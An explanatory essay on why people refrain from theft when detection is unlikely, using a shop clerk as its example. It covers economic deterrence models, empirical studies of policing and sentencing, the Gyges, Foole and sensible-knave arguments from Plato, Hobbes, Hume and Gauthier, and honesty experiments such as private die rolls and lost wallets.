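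She could also try to catch more thieves by accepting weaker evidence, but Stigler warned that convicting innocent people encourages crime, because the clerk is deterred by how much stealing raises his chance of punishment. Suppose he thinks he has a 5% chance of paying the $1,000 fine if he steals and a 2% chance of paying it for somebody else's theft if he doesn't. Stealing then adds only $30 to the fine he can expect to pay.

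Long sentences have a further weakness as deterrents, because most of the punishment lies far in the future. Becker calculated the cost of prison to an offender as a discounted sum, in which later years count for less. If the clerk discounts the future by 10% a year, doubling a sentence from ten years to twenty makes it only about 39% worse for him now. If each year matters half as much to him as the year before, the second decade adds only about 0.1%, although taxpayers would still pay for it.

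The clerk also has to know what he is risking. The *p* and *f* in the condition are his own estimates, and *Perceptual Deterrence* (Tyler, 2025) describes a model in which people respond to the risk they perceive and revise their estimate after being punished. A research summary from the US Office of Justice Programs says that laws that mainly make punishment more severe fail partly because criminals know little about the sanctions for specific crimes.

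Errors about risk can also help the owner. Mapping Ignorance's *Crime deterrence* (2017) relays Steven Durlauf and Daniel Nagin's suggestion that small changes in a very low perceived risk may have large effects, because people tend to overestimate rare events. A clerk who mistakes a 1% chance for a 3% one will treat a $6,000 fine as an expected loss of $180 instead of $60. But the owner can't rely on him to overestimate the risk.

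### Certainty and severity

Judges in Becker's time said that criminals fear a likely punishment more than a harsh one. If only the expected punishment *pf* mattered, a 10% increase in either its probability *p* or its size *f* would have the same effect. Becker inferred that offenders like risk, at least within the range of penalties they face. A 5% chance of a $1,000 fine and a 50% chance of a $100 fine both have an expected cost of $50, but someone who likes risk would prefer the first. Offenders who don't like risk could show the same pattern if they discount future punishment or don't know the penalties.

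*Deterrence*, a 2017 chapter by the criminologist Nagin, selects five studies of the threat of imprisonment that he found convincing. One was a randomized trial with people who had not paid court-ordered fines. An imminent threat of jail, even for a short time, made them much more likely to pay, and the researchers called this "the miracle of the cells". Nagin points out that they did not call it the miracle of certainty. The threatened sanction has to be unpleasant, although it need not be severe.

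The other four studies concerned longer or likelier prison terms for crimes:

- Under California's "three strikes" law, a third serious felony can bring 25 years or more. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok compared people who had two strikes with people whom prosecutors had tried for a second strike but whom courts had convicted of something lesser. Arrest rates were about 20% lower in the first group. The cost of the long sentences probably far exceeded the value of the crimes they prevented.
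- In Richmond, Virginia, federal prosecutors took over gun cases and obtained much longer sentences than state law provided. Steven Raphael and Jens Ludwig found no apparent deterrent effect.
- Florida moves offenders from juvenile to adult courts at 18, where they face much tougher treatment. David Lee and Justin McCrary looked for a sudden drop in offending at that birthday and found next to none.
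- Randi Hjalmarsson used a national survey of young men. On reaching the age of majority, they thought their chance of going to jail for stealing a car had risen by 5.2 percentage points. She found no convincing evidence that they committed fewer crimes.

Nagin concluded that the first weeks or months of a sentence deter people, but that adding years to an already long sentence deters few or none. This is roughly what we would expect if people give much less weight to punishment that is years away.

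He found much stronger evidence that police reduce crime. In September 1944, German soldiers arrested the entire Danish police force. Street crimes such as robbery rose sharply, while fraud, which police presence does less to prevent, was less affected. In Washington, crime around the National Mall fell during terror alerts, when police presence there reportedly rose by half. In a randomized experiment in Minneapolis, Lawrence Sherman and David Weisburd roughly doubled patrols at places where crime was concentrated, and calls about crime fell by 6% to 13%. Chalfin and McCrary (2013), in *The Effect of Police on Crime*, used fifty years of data on American cities to estimate that 10% more police reduce crime by about 5%, weighting each crime by the harm it does.

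Some of this effect could come from locking up the people whom the extra police arrest, but Nagin thinks most of it comes from officers standing where a would-be thief can see them. Faster responses to emergency calls and better detective work seem to do little to raise the risk of arrest. He therefore narrows the old rule about certainty, arguing that the likelihood of arrest deters people and that nobody has shown that making prison more certain after an arrest does the same. An arrest may frighten people because of what family, friends and employers will think, whatever sentence follows. This would also fit Hjalmarsson's result, since the young men she studied expected more jail but not necessarily more arrests.

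A Danish policy offers another test, because it made detection easier without changing the penalties. According to the Washington Monthly, after Denmark began collecting DNA from people charged with felonies, their later conviction rate fell by 42%. The number of crimes they committed may have fallen further, since having their DNA on file should, if anything, have made it easier to convict them of each crime.

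In their review *Criminal Deterrence*, Chalfin and McCrary (2017) broadly agree with Nagin but call the evidence for deterrence as a whole mixed. They found that crime responds to police and to the availability of decent legal jobs, but they found far less evidence that it responds to the severity of punishment. In Becker's terms, a job increases what the clerk gains by staying honest and gives him something to lose if he is caught.

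Making punishment more certain has sometimes had disappointing results. Steven Alm, a judge in Hawaii, started a probation program called Project HOPE that answered violations with immediate but short jail terms. It became a model for "swift, certain and fair" punishment, but a 2016 experiment at four sites produced negative results. A later meta-analysis, *Revisiting the effectiveness of HOPE/swift-certain-fair supervision programs*, combined 24 evaluations and found a statistically significant but small effect. People on probation may be unusually hard to deter, since they have already broken the law despite the threat of punishment. Even so, these findings should reduce confidence that a prompt, predictable penalty will work on any given person.

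"Focused deterrence" has done better. In Boston's Operation Ceasefire, police called gang members to meetings and told them that if any of them committed serious violence, the authorities would use every legal means against the whole gang, including prosecution for unrelated drug dealing. *Focused deterrence can reduce crime* reviewed 50 controlled evaluations and found 23% less crime on average where police used this approach. Offenders learn the penalty because someone tells them in person. But the approach also raises both the certainty and the severity of punishment, and usually adds community work, so nobody can say how much of the reduction comes from the threat. Nagin noted that some of the more spectacular effects first claimed for such programs turned out to be smaller when re-examined.

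Governments with fixed budgets may have to choose between making punishment more likely (raising *p*) and making it more severe (raising *f*). The Niskanen Center's *Certainty as a foundation for justice* argues that prison cells are scarce, so longer sentences leave less room to punish other crimes. Raising *f* can therefore lower *p*, and if offenders heavily discount the added years, the expected punishment, *pf*, may fall.

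### People whom threats do not stop

The threat can stop the clerk only if he understands it, believes it, minds the penalty, can control himself, and expects to escape punishment by behaving. Any of these conditions may fail.

Zeng, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Causal inference and cognitive-behavioral integration deficits drive stable variation*, used an online game to study how people learn from penalties and whether they act on what they learn. The 267 players, from 24 countries, earned points by clicking on two planets. After a while, clicks on one planet began to attract pirates who stole points. Some players worked out which planet was responsible and avoided it. Others changed their behavior only after the researchers told them. A third group kept clicking on that planet even after the researchers had explained the connection and checked that they understood it. Six months later,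 these patterns still helped predict how people played. Losing points in a game is very different from going to prison, but the results suggest that some apparently fearless offenders only need clearer information, while others would not change their behavior even if they had it.

Psychopaths, who might seem likely to belong to the third group, could learn from punishment in one experiment, but did so less well when they were pursuing a reward. Newman and Kosson (1986), in *Passive Avoidance Learning in Psychopathic and Nonpsychopathic Offenders*, gave 60 prisoners a task in which they had to learn when to respond and when to hold back. In the first version, correct responses won money and wrong ones lost it, and psychopaths made more wrong responses than the other prisoners. In the second, prisoners could only lose money, and psychopaths did as well as the others. A chance to steal from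 an open till is much more like the first version, because it offers a gain as well as a risk of punishment.

Later studies had mixed results. Arnett and Smith (1992) found that psychopaths learned to avoid punishment as well as others did, although their heart rate and skin responses to it were weaker. In *Cool and Hot Executive Function Impairments in Violent Offenders* (2013), violent offenders tended to make more errors than non-offenders, but the difference just missed statistical significance, and the size of the penalty did not clearly affect the number of errors. In *The Effect of Reduced Learning Ability on Avoidance in Psychopathy*, Oba, Katahira and Ohira (2019) found no difference in performance between students with more psychopathic traits and those with fewer, although a statistical model suggested that students with more of these traits learned more slowly from successfully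 avoiding a loss.

The results may disagree because psychopathy combines several traits. A 2022 study, *Psychopathic tendency in violent offenders is associated with reduced aversive Pavlovian inhibition*, tested how much unpleasant cues made people hold back. The cues restrained the more psychopathic offenders less, but the offenders as a group did not differ from ordinary people. According to PsyPost's *Psychopathic traits linked to distinct cognitive disruptions in learning*, researchers have since found that people who lack empathy react less to punishment, while manipulative people respond well to painful punishments and rather weakly to rewards. The evidence doesn't justify treating psychopaths as immune to threats, but it gives the owner a reason to put her warning on the till, where the clerk will see it as he reaches for the money.

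A threat also fails if nobody can carry it out. Fyfe's being, which is too powerful to punish and indifferent to condemnation, has an *f* of zero, so catching it every time would not deter it. Human beings are rarely in nearly the same position, but a shop owner's nephew who knows she will never call the police, or a dictator whose generals are loyal, may be for now.

Other people would suffer from the punishment but act anyway. For the clerk who thinks that taking the money is justice, *g* is negative, which raises the penalty needed to stop him. Punishment may also confirm his low opinion of the owner and win him sympathy among the staff. If it increases his determination more than his fear, he becomes more likely to steal.

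The British government may have had this experience in Northern Ireland. *The Impact of British Counterterrorist Strategies on Political Violence in Northern Ireland* (LaFree, Dugan and Korte, 2009) uses a statistical model to estimate how six measures against republican violence between 1969 and 1992 changed the risk of another attack. According to the Crime and Justice Research Alliance's summary, the risk rose after three of them: the detention of nearly 2,000 suspects, a policy that included treating jailed militants as ordinary criminals, and the killing of three IRA members in Gibraltar. Two others had no apparent effect. The risk fell only after Operation Motorman, a surge of more than 30,000 troops.

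These results don't show that force always backfires against people with strong convictions. Governments tend to act when they expect trouble, so some of the later attacks might have happened anyway. Six measures in one conflict are also too few to explain why Motorman was different. The drop in violence may have had as much to do with the number of soldiers on the streets, which made attacks physically harder to carry out, as with fear.

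### What incapacitation adds

Taking back the clerk's keys works regardless of his *b*, *p*, *f* or *g*, which is its main advantage over a threat. Becker and Stigler both noted that imprisonment provides some of the same protection.

Prison provides incomplete protection even during the sentence. Fyfe cites the philosopher David Boonin's point that prisoners can still harm other prisoners. Nagin and two colleagues reviewed the research and concluded that, compared with punishments such as probation, prison either has no effect on later offending or makes it slightly worse.

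Much of the money spent on long sentences also goes to holding people who would have stopped offending anyway. In a US government study, released prisoners aged 40 or over were 56% less likely to be rearrested for a violent crime within three years than those aged 24 or under. Imprisoning a man from age 25 to 55 probably prevents far fewer crimes in the last ten years than in the first ten, though each year costs about as much or more.

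Imprisonment normally comes after a crime, and only if somebody catches the offender. To lock people up before they offend, the state would have to predict who will. Stigler compared the problem to statistical sampling, since the longer a court has observed a person's behavior, the better it can estimate how likely he is to offend again. For a first offender, it has almost no record to use. The owner's time-locked safe avoids this problem because it restricts every clerk, so she doesn't have to work out which one is dishonest.

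## Does someone who expects not to be caught have a reason to hold back?

A time-locked safe stops the clerk whether or not he expects to be caught, but the owner cannot lock up everything he might take. Suppose the camera is broken this Friday and another employee has already miscounted the cash, so the clerk is sure that nobody will ever trace the missing $800 to him. He would feel no guilt either, so neither the threat of a fine nor his conscience will deter him. Philosophers have still tried to show that he would be making a mistake. Most of them grant that he cares only about his own good and argue that stealing is bad for him anyway.

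### Three people who expect to get away with it

An early version of the problem appears in book II of Plato's *Republic*. Glaucon, who wants Socrates to prove him wrong, tells of a Lydian shepherd, an ancestor of Gyges, who finds a ring that can make him invisible. The shepherd kills the king and takes over the kingdom. Glaucon regards justice as a compromise. People would most like to wrong others without being punished, and would least like to be wronged without being able to take revenge, so they agree on laws that rule out both. Someone with the ring no longer needs this compromise, so Glaucon concludes that he has no reason to be just.

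Vanderschraaf (2009) points out in *The Invisible Foole* that the shepherd could have used his ring more cleverly. He could have robbed people unseen while they went on thinking him honest, instead of making himself a tyrant. Glaucon himself says that the best life combines the greatest injustice with the greatest reputation for justice.

Thomas Hobbes discussed a wrongdoer without magical powers in chapter 15 of *Leviathan* (1651). His "Foole" says in his heart that "there is no such thing as Justice", and keeps or breaks his agreements according to what benefits him. The hard case is an agreement the other person has already kept. If the owner pays the clerk on Monday for the whole week, the clerk already has what he wanted from her, and coming to work on Tuesday looks like effort for no gain.

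David Hume's "sensible knave", who appears near the end of *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), accepts that society could not survive without respect for property and that honesty is usually the best policy. But he thinks the wisest man "observes the general rule, and takes advantage of all the exceptions." One theft will not bring society down. Pigden adds in *A 'Sensible Knave'?* that the knave does not even set a bad example, because nobody finds out.

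These wrongdoers have different grounds for confidence. The shepherd's ring makes him invisible, so he can rob strangers as easily as friends. The Foole exploits people who have trusted him, and Hobbes allows that he may say so openly. The knave accepts rules in general and relies on ordinary opportunities to break them unseen. A clerk like him would balance the till honestly for years and take money only when the camera was broken. The knave is the most realistic of them and probably the hardest to answer, since he already agrees with most arguments for honesty.

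### What Plato, Hobbes and Hume replied

Another of Socrates' companions, Adeimantus, made the task harder by forbidding any appeal to reputation or reward. Socrates had to show that justice is worth having even for a man everyone believes to be unjust. He answered that injustice corrupts the soul, and that a corrupt soul is the worst thing that can happen to anyone.

If Socrates is right, the damage, like guilt, does not depend on the clerk being caught. It would not depend on his feelings either, much as a man can be seriously ill without symptoms. So Socrates assumes only that the clerk wants what is good for him, not that he already cares about justice. But the owner would still have to persuade him that theft harms something he would recognize as his own good. If the clerk sleeps well and enjoys the money, it is hard to see what evidence the owner could offer, unless the clerk already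 thinks that being just is part of living well.

Hobbes's reason for keeping agreements was safety, and Zenzinger lays out his argument in *The Resurgence of the Foole*. People want to preserve themselves, and where there is no government, they survive only by joining with others for defense. Nobody will knowingly accept or keep a member who breaks agreements. The Foole, who breaks them, can therefore stay only as long as the others are mistaken about him, and Hobbes says a man cannot reasonably count on other people's errors for his security.

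This reply requires no kindness or conscience, so it suits a clerk who does not care. It works well against someone who announces that he breaks agreements. Robson (2015), in *Two Psychological Defenses of Hobbes's Claim Against the "Fool"*, thinks the more interesting case is a "covert, long-term" Fool, who hides his policy and has many years ahead of him. (A man with three months to live may have little to fear from expulsion.) The philosopher Gregory Kavka had already stated the main difficulty, which is that breaking the agreement is rational if the chance of discovery is small enough and the gain is large enough. In Hobbes's example expulsion probably means death, whereas the clerk would only lose his job and thinks the chance of that is zero.

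Robson tries to supply the missing reason by pointing to harms the Fool suffers even if he escapes detection. One is guilt, which is probably worst the first few times. If it fades, he may cheat so often that somebody eventually notices. With a 1% risk each time, the chance of being discovered at least once in a hundred broken agreements is about 63%. But Robson accepts that this argument applies to many Fools but not all, and it gives the clerk who feels no guilt no reason to avoid stealing just once.

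Robson also argues that the Fool will lose his trust in other people. He learns from each success how easy cheating is, and he will start to wonder who is cheating him. This argument does not assume he has a conscience, since a selfish man may also want friends and business partners he can rely on. The harm is real for some people, but rather speculative. The clerk can learn that the camera is broken without stealing anything, and if he knows he is unusual, his own willingness to steal is weak evidence about the other staff.

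Hume's reply to the knave appeals mainly to feelings. He says honest people enjoy "inward peace of mind, consciousness of integrity", and dislike treachery too strongly for money to outweigh it. Pigden observes that Hume limits these claims to people with the right sort of nature, which makes them close to a tautology, since those people already care more about doing right than about money. Hume recognized this limit, writing that if a man feels no reluctance at the thought of villainy, it will be "a little difficult" to find an answer that satisfies him.

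Hume did have one argument for people without such feelings. Knaves tend to become overconfident, and sooner or later they are tempted into cheating on a scale they can't hide, after which nobody trusts them again. Hume says honest people often have the satisfaction of watching this happen. But they see only the knaves who fail, because those who cheat "with moderation and secrecy," in his phrase, look like everybody else.

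Hume was not especially troubled, because he thought most people's hearts rebel against the knave's reasoning. He relied on institutions to restrain knaves, and recommended designing governments as if every man were one, although he thought this was false as a description of people.

### Why one theft may cost many future bargains

Hobbes's reply has a more exact modern form. Hume described two farmers whose corn ripens on different days. Each needs the other's help, but the farmer whose corn ripens first has no reason to return the favor once his own harvest is in. The other foresees this and does not help, so both lose their harvests. But if they expect to be neighbors for years, each may help now to get help next season.

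Game theorists have proved many results of this kind, called folk theorems because the early ones circulated for years before anyone published a proof. In the version that Vanderschraaf attributes to Hobbes and Hume, people keep agreements with everyone except those who have cheated first. Someone who cheats gains once, and after that nobody will deal with him.

Suppose the clerk's job is worth $100 a week more to him than his next best option. If the owner is certain to find out and dismiss him, stealing $800 gives him $900, counting this week's $100. Even without moral feelings, he does better by staying honest if he has some patience and expects the job to last more than nine weeks, including this one.

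But Vanderschraaf concludes that this does not refute the Foole, because it works only under certain conditions:

- People must expect to go on dealing with each other for a long time. A clerk in a shop that is about to close has little to lose.
- They must not all know of a last occasion. If everyone knows that there will be at most a hundred exchanges, nobody has a reason to cooperate in the hundredth. That removes the reason to cooperate in the ninety-ninth, and so on back to the first.
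- The others must actually punish cheats. If they help everyone regardless, the Foole's best policy is to exploit them all. If they help nobody, he gains nothing by being the exception.
- They must know who has cheated. Vanderschraaf extended a computer model in which agents swap blacklists, and found that cheats who falsely accuse their victims do better than honest agents. Gossip alone may therefore not be enough, which is one reason why lenders use credit bureaus.

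Someone who can commit crimes without harming his reputation seems to escape the last condition entirely.

### The Invisible Foole

Vanderschraaf imagines that the Foole has the shepherd's ring. This "Invisible Foole" wants only things like money and other people's labor, and thinks talk of a corrupt soul is meaningless. The ring also lets him look like somebody else. He can make an agreement disguised as a neighbor, take what the other party provides and vanish, leaving the neighbor to be punished. Real criminals can do some of this with masks and stolen credit card numbers. Vanderschraaf gives two arguments that even the Invisible Foole might do better to keep his agreements.

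Someone with a ring of invisibility has a reason to hold back because he might lose the ring or its power might run out. Suppose people forgive an ordinary cheat after he has made amends, but never again cooperate with anyone they discover has used a ring. A single theft with the ring then puts all its owner's future dealings at risk. Vanderschraaf reports a proof that keeping agreements is the better policy if the chance of discovery in each period is high enough and people expect their dealings to continue for long enough.

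A simplified version shows how the two combine. Let the clerk's job be worth *w* a week to him and let him steal *x* every week. Each week there is a chance *d* that the owner discovers him and dismisses him for good, and a chance *c* that the job would otherwise continue into the next week. Honesty is worth *w*/(1 − *c*) in total, and stealing is worth (*w* + *x*)/(1 − *c*(1 − *d*)). Honesty pays better when

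*d* > *x*(1 − *c*)/(*wc*).

If the job is worth $100 a week, the clerk steals $60 a week, and the job has a 99% chance of continuing each week, a weekly risk of being caught of about 0.6% is enough to make stealing a bad bet. If the chance of continuing is only 90%, the risk has to be about 6.7%. So a clerk with a good long-term job may have a selfish reason to be honest even when detection is very unlikely, but that reason is still the threat of a very large penalty. If *d* is zero, the condition cannot hold, so the argument gives a man who is certain his ring will hide him no reason to be honest, except that he ought to be less certain.

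In his other argument, Vanderschraaf assumes that the Invisible Foole's ring never fails. His victims cannot punish him without knowing who he is, but they can stop trusting everybody. Suppose that each time someone keeps an agreement and gets cheated, there is some chance that they never keep an agreement again. They then let down other people, some of whom also stop keeping agreements. In time the refusal to cooperate may spread through the whole community, leaving the Invisible Foole with nobody to exploit. Similarly, a shop owner who keeps losing money to an employee she cannot identify might dismiss all her staff or close the shop, and the thief would lose his job too.

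This argument doesn't require the Foole to be caught or to have a conscience, but it depends heavily on how other people react. Enough victims must stop trusting the innocent as well as the guilty, the distrust must spread, and the Foole must expect to be around when it reaches him. His own thefts must also make a noticeable difference, which is plausible in a shop with four employees. In a large city, he can give the knave's answer that one more theft won't cause any considerable breach in society. It would also be odd for a community to respond to cheating this way, since an honest mistake that looked like cheating could set off the same collapse.

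Vanderschraaf doesn't think either argument is conclusive. The Invisible Foole has no reason to assume in advance that people are this unforgiving. If they are, he may have a good selfish reason to be just, and if they are not, using the ring may be prudent.

### Gauthier's argument that honest people get better partners

A clerk who stays honest only to protect his future wages will steal when he thinks that stealing won't put them at risk. The philosopher David Gauthier therefore thought that such a person "exhibits no real constraint" (quoted in Zenzinger). In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he asked what kind of person it benefits us to be, instead of which acts benefit us.

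Gauthier compared two kinds of people. A "straightforward maximizer" (here, an exploiter) does whatever serves him best given what others are doing, so he breaks an agreement when that benefits him. A "constrained maximizer" (here, a cooperator) keeps fair and mutually useful agreements with people she believes will keep them too, even when she could gain by cheating. But she treats people she recognizes as exploiters the way they would treat her.

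An exploiter has every option a cooperator has and can also cheat, so he would seem to do better if other people treated both the same way. But Gauthier argued that how people treat someone depends on what they think of him. If everyone could read everyone else's character perfectly, cooperators would work with each other and refuse to work with exploiters, who would never get a chance to cheat them.

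People are not that easy to read. Gauthier called them "translucent", meaning that others can judge their character better than by guesswork but without certainty. Esmaeili (2021), in *Prisoner's Dilemma in Maximization constrained*, sets out the calculation he made for this case. A successful exploiter gets 1 and his victim gets 0. Two people who cooperate get *u*₂ each, and two people who do not cooperate get *u*₁ each, where *u*₂ is larger than *u*₁ and both are between 0 and 1. Three chances matter:

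- *p* is the chance that two cooperators who meet recognize each other and cooperate. (It is no longer the chance of getting caught.)
- *q* is the chance that an exploiter who meets a cooperator sees what she is while she fails to see what he is, so that he exploits her.
- *r* is the share of cooperators in the population.

A cooperator can expect *u*₁ as a starting point. With chance *rp*, she meets another cooperator and they recognize each other, which adds *u*₂ − *u*₁. With chance (1 − *r*)*q*, an exploiter takes advantage of her, and she loses the *u*₁ she would otherwise have had. Her expected payoff is

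*u*₁ + *rp*(*u*₂ − *u*₁) − (1 − *r*)*qu*₁.

An exploiter also starts from *u*₁. With chance *rq*, he meets a cooperator and exploits her, which adds 1 − *u*₁. His expected payoff is

*u*₁ + *rq*(1 − *u*₁).

It pays to be a cooperator when her payoff is larger than his. Taking *u*₁ from both sides and moving her losses to the right gives

*rp*(*u*₂ − *u*₁) > *rq*(1 − *u*₁) + (1 − *r*)*qu*₁.

Dividing both sides by *rq*(*u*₂ − *u*₁) gives Gauthier's condition:

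*p*/*q* > (1 − *u*₁)/(*u*₂ − *u*₁) + (1 − *r*)*u*₁/(*r*(*u*₂ − *u*₁)).

The first term on the right compares what an exploiter gains by cheating with what cooperators gain by working together. The second term represents a cooperator's losses to exploiters and grows as exploiters become more common.

If *u*₁ is 1/3, *u*₂ is 2/3 and *r* is 1/2, the first term is (2/3)/(1/3) = 2 and the second is (1/2 × 1/3)/(1/2 × 1/3) = 1. *p*/*q* must therefore exceed 3, so cooperators must be more than three times as likely to recognize each other as to fall victim to an exploiter they meet. If *p* is 60% and *q* is 20%, cooperators and exploiters both expect exactly 0.4. If cooperators get better at spotting exploiters and *q* falls to 10%, a cooperator expects about 0.42 and an exploiter about 0.37.

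With the same payoffs, the required ratio depends on how many cooperators there are:

| Share of cooperators | *p*/*q* must exceed |
|---|---|
| 90% | about 2.1 |
| 50% | 3 |
| 25% | 5 |
| 10% | 11 |

So honesty is most likely to benefit a person where most people are already honest. Where nearly everyone is an exploiter, a newcomer would have to be extremely good at telling cooperators from exploiters to benefit from cooperating. *Constrained maximization reconsidered* (Franssen 1994) suggests that the argument may apply only to one person who joins a population that simply follows rules. If everybody else is also choosing whether to be a cooperator or an exploiter, that person cannot treat *r* as fixed.

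### Who escapes Gauthier's argument

The clerk may be an excellent liar. Gauthier's *p* and *q* describe people in general, but the clerk has to decide based on how well others can read him. If he can spot every cooperator and none of them ever sees through him, his *q* is 1, so *p*/*q* cannot be more than 1. The right-hand side of the condition is always more than 1, because exploiting someone has a higher payoff than cooperating with them. The condition therefore never holds for a perfect deceiver, whatever the payoffs.

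Gauthier answered that people ought to get better at judging sincerity, and that the real irrationality is neglecting to. That is sensible advice for the owner, but deceivers can practice too. The 1996 article *A Multi-Stage Game Model of Morals by Agreement* argues that ability is not enough, and that everyone must also know how good everyone else is at reading people, which is a lot to assume even in a small shop.

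Another difficulty is that people can change. Zenzinger reports an objection from the philosopher Richmond Campbell. Suppose one person sees that another is a cooperator and commits to cooperating with her. She still gets more by cheating than by cooperating, so she now has a reason to become an exploiter. He can foresee this, so he will not commit in the first place. Similarly, the owner may have hired the clerk because she could see that he was honest. By Friday night he already has the job, so he no longer needs to be honest to get it.

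To block this, Gauthier has to say that a rational person would give up the ability to change back. Perhaps some people can do this through habit or upbringing. But a clerk who could no longer bring himself to cheat would have something close to a moral aversion to cheating, so he would no longer be the clerk who does not care. Gauthier has then given him a selfish reason to become a different person earlier in life, but that does not give him a reason to hold back if he reaches the till on Friday unchanged.

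According to *David Gauthier's Contractarian Moral Theory* (Uzan-Milofsky, 2006), Gauthier answered Glaucon that a truly just person has feelings that respond to justice as such, and that someone who would behave unjustly with the ring was never truly just. This may well be true, but like Hume's point about peace of mind, it describes people who already care about justice.

Uzan-Milofsky also asks how cooperators can shut exploiters out. In her example, a group of athletes agree not to take steroids. If one of them suspects that a single rival will cheat, he cannot take steroids against that rival alone, so he must either take them against everyone or stay clean and risk losing. Likewise, a town cannot easily stop a tax cheat from using the roads. Keeping exploiters out may take guards, records and tollbooths, and Gauthier had criticized Hobbes's reliance on a sovereign partly because enforcement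 costs money. Uzan-Milofsky writes that by 1993 Gauthier had given up several key points of the theory, though he never stopped believing that some argument of this kind would succeed. *Morality and rationality* (Browne 2005) examines Hobbes, Hume and Gauthier and concludes that none of them shows that self-interest always favors keeping the rules.

Even if the argument succeeded completely, it would protect only people who have something to offer. In Gauthier's condition, *u*₂ − *u*₁ is what two people gain by working together. If *u*₂ falls from 2/3 to 0.4 in the example above, the required ratio rises from 3 to 15. If they gain nothing by working together, no ratio is high enough. The argument may therefore not protect small children, animals and people too ill to work, unless somebody useful to the exploiter cares about them.

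Arguments from reputation have the same gap. Pigden finds it in Jane Austen's novels, where rank and charm often shield people from the consequences of treating others badly. A knave who is reasonably decent to his equals and superiors can exploit those below him without losing the respect of anyone whose opinion matters to him. The clerk might never steal from the owner's till, because he wants to keep his job, but still shortchange a confused old man who will not notice and whom nobody would believe.

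## What do people do when they cannot be caught, and can the chance of being caught be raised?

The owner would like to know how many people are honest when nobody will find out, whether or not they have a reason to be. Economists have measured this by giving people chances to cheat that nobody could trace to them.

### Private die rolls

Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi (2008), in *Lies in Disguise*, gave students in Zurich a die at the end of an unrelated experiment and asked them to roll it in private, with no experimenter in the room. Students received as many Swiss francs as the number they reported, except that a 6 paid nothing. Only the first roll counted, but the experimenters encouraged everyone to roll several more times, so the number left showing on the die did not reveal the first roll. Someone who cared only about money would always report a 5.

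If everyone had been honest, students would have reported each number about 16.7% of the time. Among the 389 taking part for the first time, 35% reported a 5, 27% a 4, and only 6.4% a 6. We can't tell which students lied, but we can use the totals to limit how many were honest. People rarely lie to earn nothing, so those who reported a 6 were presumably honest. Honest students should have rolled each of the other numbers about as often, so at most 39% of the students were honest, which is six times the share who reported a 6. The share of 5s was about 18 points too high. Students who would always claim a 5 really roll one a sixth of the time, so only five-sixths of them add to that excess, and they made up at most 22% of the group.

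Many of the others lied but took less than they could have. More students reported a 4 than chance would predict, which earned them four francs and looked less suspicious than a 5. They may have been trying to look honest to themselves as much as to the experimenters, because the pattern barely changed when students took their own coins from an envelope and dropped the rest, sealed, into an anonymous box. A clerk might similarly take $200 of the $800 and feel that he isn't really a thief. Some of this restraint has little to do with honesty, though. When 34 students could simply choose a payment, with no die roll to report, five still took less than the maximum.

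Students who came back for another session were less honest. Among 111 of them, the share claiming the top payoff rose from 32% to 52%, so as many as 42% may have been full liars. Perhaps they had become surer that nobody could check, or lying once had made it easier to lie again.

*Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2016) combined 90 studies of this kind, with 44,390 participants in 47 countries. The average report was 0.23 on a scale where 0 is the average for an honest group and 1 means that everyone claims the maximum. In a typical experiment with a top payment of $1, participants took an average of 62 cents, compared with 50 cents if everyone were honest and $1 if everyone lied as much as possible. Raising the possible gain from a few cents to $50 made almost no difference. Unlike the returning students in Zurich, people who made many reports in one study claimed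 slightly less over time, though this is rather different from coming back for another session.

Abeler and colleagues then ran new experiments with more than 1,600 people to find out why people hold back from lying. In one, participants drew from an urn and reported whether they had won. Increasing the share of winning draws from 10% to 60% raised the share who lied by almost 30 percentage points, presumably because a claim to have won is less suspicious when winning is common. People also lied less when the experimenters could look up the true draw afterwards, even though a double-blind procedure was meant to protect them from any consequences. Abeler and colleagues concluded that people want both to be honest and to look honest. The wish to look honest depends on what others might think, so it would restrain the clerk less on a Friday when another employee has already miscounted the cash.

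### Lost wallets and an unenforced tax

The stakes in these experiments were small, and the participants knew that researchers were studying them. *Civic honesty around the globe* (Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues, 2019) tested people who did not know they were being studied. Research assistants handed in 17,303 "lost" wallets at the reception desks of banks, hotels, museums, post offices and public offices in 40 countries. Each time, the assistant claimed to have found the wallet on the street, asked the employee to take care of it, and left. The wallets were transparent cases containing a key, a grocery list and business cards with the owner's email address. Some also contained local money worth $13.45.

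Employees contacted the owner about 40% of the time if the wallet had no money in it and 51% of the time if it did. In the United States, Britain and Poland, Cohn and colleagues also tested wallets containing $94.15. Employees there reported 46% of the wallets with no money, 61% of those with the smaller amount and 72% of those with $94.15. A group of 299 people had predicted that the rate in the United States would instead fall from 73% to 55% as the money increased, and academic economists' predictions were only somewhat more accurate.

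Security cameras and the presence of other people made no meaningful difference to the pattern, so fear of getting caught does not explain it. Concern for the owner explains part of the honesty, since employees were 9 percentage points more likely to report a wallet if it held a key, which was useful only to the owner. The effect of the money itself seems to come from conscience. People surveyed in the same three countries said that keeping a fuller wallet would feel more like stealing. The internal sanction *g* in the condition *b* < *pf* + *g* therefore rises with the gain *b*, and for some people it rises faster than *b* does.

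Even so, employees did not report 28% of the wallets containing $94.15. Some of them may have forgotten, or put the wallet in a drawer for the owner to collect, so they were not necessarily all stealing. The average reporting rate varied from 14% to 76% between countries.

Most people underpaid a German church tax when the church did not check their payments. Protestants in part of Bavaria owe their church district between €5 and €100 a year, depending on income. The district sends each member a letter, and the member works out the amount and pays it. The church had the right to check these payments against state tax records but had never used it. *Extrinsic and Intrinsic Motivations for Tax Compliance* (Dwenger, Kleven and colleagues, 2014) compared the two. Among members who got the usual letter, 20.9% paid at least what they owed. The other 79.1% underpaid, and 91.9% of the underpayers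 (about 73% of all these members) paid nothing.

Most members seem to have known that the church did not check, because telling some of them so hardly changed what they paid. More than half of those who met their obligation paid exactly what they owed, although any other amount would have been just as safe. Dwenger and colleagues take this as evidence that these members felt a duty to obey the law, since someone who only wanted to support the parish would have little reason to pay exactly the amount the law required.

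| Situation | Took or kept everything | Why the true share of people who don't care may be lower |
|---|---|---|
| Die roll, first session | at most 22% | the figure is an upper limit |
| Die roll, second session | at most 42% | the figure is an upper limit |
| Wallet with $94.15 | 28% did not report it | some forgot or kept it safe for the owner |
| Church tax | 73% paid nothing | some ignored or misunderstood the letter |

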